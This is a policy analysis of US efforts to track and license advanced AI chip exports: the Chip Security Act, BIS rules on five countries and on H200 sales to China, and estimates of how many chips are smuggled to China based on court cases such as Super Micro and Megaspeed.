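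Huizenga's amendment requires a narrower check than Cotton's bill does. Cotton's bill would make a licence holder report a server that had moved from its approved site in Malaysia to Indonesia, or to a different user in the same city. The amendment's required check covers only illegal diversion to countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. It might miss the move to Indonesia, even though the server could be on its way to China.

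The list of methods also weakens the claim that the Act would track every chip, since the Act would cover all chips but not require direct evidence for each one. An American cloud company could attest that all its chips abroad were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that the company kept continuous, secure control of them, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could vary the method by region and company according to risk, so buyers might be treated differently.

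On-site audits are useful for data centres without an internet connection, as the campaign group CAIS Action Fund points out in defending the bill. However, the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly built to defeat an audit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee version of March 2026 asked for "periodic" audits, when inspectors need to arrive at random or with little notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Huizenga kept the word "periodic" in June, though Commerce could still require surprise visits in its final rule.

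Huizenga's version gives Commerce more discretion in other ways. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires it to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so cautious recommendations could lead to a weak rule. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other conditions, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and that existing powers could not deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

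Both versions would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of each chip's location and current user, which BIS now lacks. Cotton's bill would let Commerce demand the necessary information from companies that hold an export licence or other authorisation. Huizenga's amendment would extend that power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip, including resellers that have never applied for a licence.

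Neither version would immediately cover existing chips. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a server already running in Singapore would not be covered until its next declared move. Huizenga's amendment also exempts chips inside the United States. A smuggler could buy servers there and secretly ship them abroad, and nothing would report their arrival unless the manufacturer had also put the tracking software on its domestic chips.

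The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By mid-July the Act was due to go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, according to a news report reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for half a century, so legislators often attach other measures to it. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final bill, along with the Match Act on chipmaking equipment and the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China.

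As of 4 December, Congress had neither released the final text nor passed it. Eastland, a journalist covering the negotiations, cites unnamed people who said the measures had undergone "minimal changes", without specifying which earlier version they meant. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that negotiators kept a choice of methods, as in Huizenga's amendment. The description doesn't show what they did with the deadlines, the reporting duty or the waiver.

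On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that reports which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025, though many of those are in the United States. Nvidia's requirement applies only to a group of customers it considered risky, whereas the Act would make every exporter of data-centre chips account for them.

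### A licence to run

Even a perfect tracking system would leave a smuggled chip working. In May 2025 Foster told Reuters that regulators should also write rules to stop chips from starting up without the proper export licence. The Act has never required this. Cotton's bill asked Commerce to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, but Huizenga's amendment omits that study. The amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a "kill switch", a means of disabling a chip remotely, though it does not ban such a requirement.

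Foster now plans a separate bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Under a tracking scheme, a smuggler who blocks a chip's signals still has a working chip, and officials have one more case to investigate in a country that may not admit them. If the chip needed a valid licence to run, blocking its signals would make it useless. Smugglers would then have less reason to buy it, and officials would not have to find it.

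The same feature makes mistakes more harmful. A false alarm in a tracking system leads to an inquiry into an honest customer, but wrongly refusing a licence could shut down a hospital's servers. Foreign governments would have to accept that Washington, or anyone who stole the keys that authenticate the licences, could switch off their data centres. Foster's proposal therefore fits poorly with the promise that security measures will make American chips easier to sell abroad.

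## The case for looser, targeted monitoring

Most critics of universal tracking accept the export controls and object only to checking everyone. They make two main arguments, which can lead to different policies. The risk-based argument is that officials lack the time to check everyone and should focus on cases where diversion is likely. The market-first argument is that most buyers are honest, and that heavy checks drive them to other suppliers and leave the United States less secure.

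### Putting checks where diversion is likely

An investigator who spends a week on a university's servers can't spend that week on a reseller that opened last month. This is why, in the earlier invented example, the targeted search did better once investigators' time was limited.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, adds that a chip's location means little until someone knows who is using it. The same signal from Singapore could come from a chip that serves an American firm's cloud customers or from one that a China-linked middleman is using to train models. Hoefer would rather find out who acquires the chips, how they use them and whether they are likely to pass them on. Hoefer proposes better customer vetting, tighter oversight of resellers, monitoring of cloud services, and diplomacy with allies to stop rerouting. Hoefer argues that universal tracking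 would burden honest firms with costs and false alarms while smugglers continued to hide behind intermediaries and complicated financing.

The Singapore example is a good argument against relying on location alone, but a chip that turns up in Shenzhen needs no further context. Hoefer claimed in May 2025 that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale, which is harder to defend now that Nvidia's own tracking software is in use. Some alternatives are also intrusive, such as monitoring how cloud customers use their chips, which would expose more of their secrets than a location signal does.

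Targeted monitoring also depends on knowing where the risk is, and much of that knowledge has to come from sellers. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar told the Commerce Department that getting chipmakers to vet their customers adequately was still a critical problem.

### Keeping honest buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, said its members opposed diversion but could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing to require them could undermine worldwide trust in American chips.

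DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have sound commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but objects to a government mandate because it would give the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location features could also introduce security weaknesses, which would affect allies that use the same chips.

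The most persuasive version of the argument is that a foreign bank that can't rule out American surveillance may buy from another supplier, even if no one has proved that tracking is harmful. The United States would then lose the sale, the seller's records, any licence conditions and its legal jurisdiction over the chips. Wide use of American chips is therefore a security gain in itself. The BIS press release on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), similarly commits the United States to promoting the worldwide adoption of its technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

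The weak point in this case is the claim that buyers will switch to another supplier. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, so there is little sign yet of buyers leaving, although a loss of trust could take years to affect sales. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but the quality of its chips is disputed. The House Select Committee on China (2025) questioned reports that White House officials had judged a Huawei system as good as one of Nvidia's best. Supporters of the Act also deny that it is a blanket mandate and, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, stress that it has always focused on data-centre processors. Huizenga's June amendment, which accepts audits and company attestations, partly addresses the complaint about on-chip mechanisms.

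In October 2026 Nvidia was still dismissing the known diversion as insignificant, but on 30 November it announced that it would limit the types and quantities of chips it exports and check customers' sites after delivery, alongside its new tracking requirement. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress that week. CBS News reports that Nvidia also backed legislation to give the new rules on remote access explicit legal authority.

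This is a risk-based programme, since Nvidia chooses which customers to watch most closely. The company acted under heavy political pressure, so the change is weak evidence about which argument is right. But Nvidia evidently expects at least some customers to accept tracking rather than leave.

### Licences for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement depends on the destination, not the use, so it covers shipments to a Malaysian hospital as well as to a Malaysian reseller. It also covers transfers within each country, such as a resale from one Malaysian company to another.

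BIS decides applications case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the export controls in the buyer's country, and that country's cooperation with BIS on enforcement. An honest buyer could therefore be denied chips because its government is lax about export controls or enforcement.

A supplier needs no licence if the buyer or end user, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, any further users, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can keep filling a data centre in Malaysia while BIS learns how many chips arrived. The reports don't have to include serial numbers, and BIS can't use a delivery record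 to determine where the chips are months later.

American ownership is a reasonable sign of low risk, because officials can reach an American parent company more easily than a foreign reseller. It does not prove honesty, as the charges against Super Micro employees suggest. The exemption also does not cover every use an American company might make of the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the separate control on data centres serving Chinese companies has no exception for American operators.

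BIS chose the five countries because they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also cites concerns that controlled equipment is going without authorisation to companies and countries of concern, as quoted in Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026).

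For the four Southeast Asian countries, the circumstantial evidence is the outsized chip imports that McGuire described, though National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of the growth in imports to renting by Chinese companies, which appeared lawful at the time. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule gives no reason for it and suggests that the most likely one is a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém.

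BIS now treats the five countries more strictly than some countries it already covered. The table follows A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Groups D:1 and D:4 are older lists of countries that BIS considers sensitive for national security or missile technology.

| Destination | Is a licence needed because of the destination? | BIS's starting position |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau, for H200-class chips | Yes | Case by case |
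| China and Macau, for stronger chips; other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Refuse |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer is American-owned | Case by case |
| Most countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes | Approve |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for certain pre-approved companies | Approve |
| Most other countries | No | The headquarters and data-centre rules still apply |

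The exception for the Emirates comes from Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Selling H200s to China

The five-country licences apply the risk-based argument. BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is closer to the market-first argument. For chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, it replaced BIS's presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, subject to several conditions.

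A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it was on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as its H100, well under the limit. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is less than 0.4% below it. Nvidia's B200 is far above the limit.

For each product, the volume cap limits the total TPP shipped to China and Macau to 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so the cap is in effect a limit on the number of chips. If a million H200s were sold to American customers for use in the United States, up to 500,000 could be shipped to China and Macau.

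BIS (2026) bases its cap on exports to China on American sales from the product's launch to the date of the application. If American customers bought a million H200s over two years and then switched to a newer chip, Nvidia could still send 500,000 to China in the third year, when it sold hardly any at home. The exporter must also show that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. These conditions protect American supply, but the cap rises with every chip sold at home and isn't based on how much computing power would be safe for China to have.

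Every shipment must pass through the United States, where an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale confirms that the chips perform as the application says. The laboratory may test a representative sample of each batch. This testing would catch an exporter that understated a chip's power, but not a buyer that planned to pass the chips on.

The customer checks are meant to deal with that buyer. The exporter must do the following:

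- certify that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that no such user will get remote access to them;
- describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for vetting its own customers;
- list any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela;
- verify that a buyer who rents out the chips will not give models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

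BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't require a location check or a visit after delivery. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. This estimate covers only the time to fill in forms, and properly investigating a customer would take far longer.

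Even careful vetting may not separate a Chinese company from the Chinese state. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*, witnesses told a House committee that it would be nearly impossible to stop privately bought chips from aiding China's armed forces. They object to selling the chips at all, and closer monitoring would answer that objection only if inspectors could tell what the chips were computing.

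### Nearly 900,000 approved chips

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish normally confidential licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives the exact number approved from December 2025 to May 2026 as 879,868.

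BIS approved about a quarter of what companies requested. Measured by TPP, the approved chips would still be enough for about 430 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. If China receives them, the diversion of a few thousand chips looks less important by comparison.

Several of the approvals each allowed one supplier to sell 75,000 chips to one buyer. Tencent and its subsidiaries were approved for 150,000 because both Nvidia and AMD had licences to supply them. Alibaba was approved for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. These four companies, which account for 31% of the approved chips, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

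According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, McGuire, the former Biden official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. Commerce answered that the January rule had added significant security requirements. The approvals did not necessarily break that rule, which uses the export regulations' definition of a military user rather than the Pentagon's list. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon put some of the buyers on its list only after BIS had approved their licences.

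The committee also says Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries in its sales. If the suspicion is right, Nvidia's vetting failed. The licence applications at least gave officials those intermediaries' names before any chips moved.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Nvidia had sold no H200s there by 24 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them. The customer checks have therefore barely been tested.

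### When smugglers change countries

Smugglers can look up which countries are subject to export licensing and buy through others. A reseller that can't get a licence for Malaysia could set up a company in a country where it doesn't need one, order servers there and secretly send them on to China. That company would look no riskier than legitimate buyers in the same country.

Supporters of targeting reply that officials can update the list. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports or tightening chip licensing. Governments not on the list therefore have some reason to police their own resellers.

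Targeted monitoring works only if officials react faster than smugglers move, and BIS has a poor record. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licences in May 2025 and took 18 months to require licences for the five countries. The power to add countries may shorten the next delay, but each addition will offend a government whose help BIS needs.

Officials must first notice that the trade has moved. The monthly reports cover only American-owned buyers in the five listed countries, and a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to an unlisted country does not pass through the American export-filing system. Officials could close some of this gap by asking for similar reports on sales everywhere. BIS could then see a sudden rise in orders before it had a smuggling case to investigate. Sellers would have more paperwork, though much less than under universal tracking.

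Supporters of close monitoring and supporters of looser monitoring agree on more than their public statements suggest. The first four rows of the table list the points they agree on, and the other six list the factual questions they disagree about.

| Question | Supporters of close monitoring | Supporters of looser monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government stop smuggling to barred buyers? | Yes | Yes |
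| Should sellers vet buyers and resellers? | Yes | Yes |
| Should lawful exports of American chips grow? | Yes | Yes |
| Can any check catch every smuggler? | No | No |
| How many chips do smugglers divert? | Enough to matter, because a few thousand can train a strong model | Too few to change China's position, or few enough routes to target |
| Can a check establish where an exported chip is? | Well enough to show which chips need a closer look | Not reliably at scale, and location alone doesn't identify the user |
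| Could control of a few producers replace tracking? | No, because buyers can divert a chip after a lawful sale | To a large extent, because a few big companies are easier to supervise than thousands of buyers |
| Can sellers identify the real user, including one who rents? | Often not, because resellers and shell companies hide it | Usually, with better vetting and closer oversight of resellers and cloud companies |
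| Do officials have the means to act on the results? | Automatic checks would help a small staff decide where to look | Universal checks would bury a small staff in false alarms |
| What do close checks cost? | Little beside the security gain, and they could open new markets | Sales, foreign trust and possibly the security of the chips |

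## How many chips are diverted to China

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, press investigations and sellers' advertisements. The most detailed study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% probability that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two.

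In the central estimate, smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's, enough for about 320 clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. At the top of the range, they would provide most of China's AI computing power. The estimate covers only chips physically in China, not those Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Estimating from known cases

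Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful trade and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made two estimates of the total number smuggled, one from diversion cases and one from the Chinese resale market.

The first estimate starts from 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then made three adjustments:

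- Some of the chips may never have reached China. In the largest case, which concerns servers made by Super Micro, the model assumes that between half and all of them did. In the second largest, which concerns the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, it assumes anything from none to all.
- Some allegations may be false or exaggerated. The model treats the reports as about 80% accurate.
- Some smuggling never comes to light. The model assumes that journalists and officials have detected about 25% of it, with a range of 10% to 80%, although a note to the estimate gives 60% as the upper limit.

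A simplified version of the calculation starts with the midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed, which imply that about 191,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China. Multiplying by 80% leaves 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000. The table changes one assumption at a time in the simplified version to show how much each one matters.

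| Assumption | Lower total | Higher total |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling that comes to light | 190,000 (if 80%) | 1,530,000 (if 10%) |
| Share of Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | 430,000 (if none) | 790,000 (if all) |
| Share of the Super Micro servers that reached China | 500,000 (if half) | 720,000 (if all) |
| Accuracy of the reports | 470,000 (if 61%) | 720,000 (if 94%) |

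The detection rate causes most of the uncertainty, and it has the weakest support. Epoch AI chose it by comparison with the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%), but chip smuggling may not resemble either. At least one large case was not on the list. In October 2026 American officials arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, according to AFP's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026).

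### Estimating from the resale market

The second estimate is possible because selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. Seventy dealers selling at those rates would sell between about 14,000 and 840,000 chips in total, so this method is no more precise than the first.

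Epoch AI's model allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in those months. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and raised its total to include the rest. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

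Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the estimate from diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging cancels some of the errors, so the combined range is narrower than either original. This is reasonable if the errors are unrelated, but both estimates draw on press investigations, so an exaggerated report could push both up. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is therefore less secure than it looks, since it is above the lower limits of both original estimates (180,000 and 230,000).

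### Other estimates with the same inputs

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the first careful estimate. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips diverted to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model simulates two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order large quantities directly from server builders or chip designers, and send some of the chips on to China.

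CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' descriptions of their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have or the same chips as another dealer.

The newsletter ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the diverted total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, about 16% of the computing power it estimates Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates, with medians in H100-equivalents and 90% ranges in brackets.

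| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The first two figures in the middle column add up to 415,000, less than ChinaTalk's total, because ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as a full H100, whereas CNAS assumed that about a third of them were older, slower A100s. Epoch AI's totals are higher mainly because it assumes a larger share of newer chips. Its estimate of the number of chips is closer to the earlier ones, at 466,000 over the two years compared with 378,000 for the two earlier estimates combined.

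The similar results are weaker confirmation than they appear, because the estimates share sources and methods. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its dealer method, its 2024 number of dealers and most of its sales range from CNAS. Both 2025 estimates also depend on the Financial Times report and the Super Micro indictment. News of the Super Micro case alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000.

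### Customs records and purchase contracts

Customs data provide a check independent of dealers' claims and indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises this comparison from September 2026.

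Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because an exporter in Malaysia has much more reason to disguise AI servers than the importer in China does. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million that were bound for another Asian country and falsely described as electrical components. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) also reports that officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five attempts, including one in June involving 72 servers.

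The gap may also have innocent explanations. Malaysia may record goods that travel through Hong Kong as exports to Hong Kong, while China records them as imports from Malaysia. Differences in classification, which probably caused the mismatch between American and Taiwanese figures, could also explain part of this gap, though this one is larger, at a factor of six. If the whole $3.2 billion were AI servers at the Super Micro case's average of about $31,000 a chip, it would represent about 100,000 chips. That would be a large flow through one country, but it cannot confirm a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

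Purchase contracts are better evidence of who ends up with the chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) identifies at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Many were included in large orders for other equipment, and the sellers were often regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. One buyer, a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry, ordered four A100s.

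C4ADS also found shipping records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. One Hong Kong company accounted for $8.7 million of this trade on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of the shipments may be legitimate, since companies that test chips in Vietnam have good reason to send them across borders.

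C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips named in the documents. That is probably right, but the total can't be estimated from the study. The contracts and shipments total about $15 million, less than 1% of the sales in the Super Micro case. A purchase in 2025 also doesn't prove recent smuggling, because Nvidia could lawfully sell the A100 and A800 to China before the controls covered them.

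### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro, which is not a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself. It allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

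The $2.5 billion is the value of the purchases, and the only specific figure for servers that reached China is $510 million. Prosecutors also allege that most of the company's orders went there, so Epoch AI assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. If only $510 million worth arrived, the case would account for about 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 141,000 on the list.

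Existing checks reached the buyer, but late. Super Micro audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left, and the Commerce Department inspected in December. Prosecutors say the accused displayed their dummy servers both times. BIS had put shipments to the buyer on hold well before the case became public. The court unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026, nearly two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began in October 2023.

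One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls and to other charges, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant was still a fugitive. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but the charges he admitted don't depend on how much of the $2.5 billion went to China.

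### The Megaspeed investigation

The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker, though the quantities are nearly as large. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Some may have been awaiting installation. An October 2025 letter published by Senator Cotton's office cites a press report that American officials had found chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

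The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?*. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments. By early December 2026 the Justice Department was also investigating, but prosecutors had announced no charges.

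In late November 2026 the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte confirmed that a rack in a Shanghai data centre, with 72 of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, was one it had sold to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents linked the rack to a site associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte had obtained the required export permits and a written promise not to resell to restricted destinations. The serial numbers led back to the buyer only after someone had found the rack in China.

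The Information, a technology news site, made a much larger allegation, that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If the figure is correct, other companies must have bought many of the chips, because it exceeds the number of processors Bloomberg traced to Megaspeed. Epoch AI's list, which includes only 50,000 chips for Megaspeed, would also be far from complete.

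### Operation Gatekeeper

Prosecutors have established the most in Operation Gatekeeper, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s under false shipping descriptions. Prosecutors also charged two other men over related schemes, but those charges had not been proven when the department announced them in December 2025.

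Less than a third of the $160 million worth of chips in a Houston-area smuggling case reached China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* cites prosecutors' estimate that about $50 million worth did, and Epoch AI cites a figure of 1,776 chips from the plea agreement. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports the US attorney's statement that officers had kept about $100 million worth from leaving the country.

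The authorities acted faster here than in the other two cases. Hsu's first shipment left for Singapore on 25 November 2024, and Commerce Department agents stopped another in Atlanta three months later. On 12 May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers relabelling chips at a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment there the next day. Agents could open the crates because the goods were still in the United States, whereas in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases the chips had lawfully left the country before the alleged diversion.

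### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia used to say there was "no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. In November 2025, its spokesman John Rizzo argued that data centres are so large and complex that smuggling for them is "extremely difficult and risky", according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Rizzo also said the company tracked all transactions, including second-hand sales, and did not support or repair restricted products. By October 2026, Nvidia was instead calling the known diversion insignificant.

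On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer", and that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its products. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

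This testimony abandons the claim that there was no evidence of diversion, but it leaves open whether the amount is negligible. Even the central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which is small relative to Nvidia's business but not relative to China's supply. The bottom of Epoch AI's range equals about a quarter of the computing power China had bought lawfully or made itself by the end of 2025. Nvidia could reasonably reply that most of this is allegation and extrapolation. The 1,776 chips in the Hsu plea come to less than 0.2% of that lawful and domestic supply.

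Nvidia's view holds only if most of the Super Micro servers stayed outside China, Megaspeed's missing chips have an innocent explanation, and officials have already found most of the smuggling. Each is possible, but all three together are unlikely given the Malaysian trade gap, the dealers' open advertising and the later charges against Earthmade's owner. Rizzo's point about support is more persuasive as a claim about how useful smuggled chips are than about how many there are. ChinaTalk notes that nobody knows how well large clusters of smuggled chips run without Nvidia's help.

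### A few large diversions or many small ones

The two largest cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of known diversions. The third-largest case involves 10,000 chips, and several involve fewer than 500. Large schemes are easier to notice, because a company that orders $2.5 billion worth of servers attracts more attention than one that orders a single crate. Small diversions therefore probably make up a larger share of all diversion than of the list.

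The resale market looks more fragmented. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers, many of whom handled only dozens of chips a month. Costello (2026) traced 374 companies through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records. But many dealers can get their chips from the same large diversion. If 70 dealers each sold 36 chips a month, they would sell about 30,000 a year, roughly a fifth of CNAS's median for 2024. Larger networks would have to supply the rest, and there is some evidence that they existed. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites interviews with participants in eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

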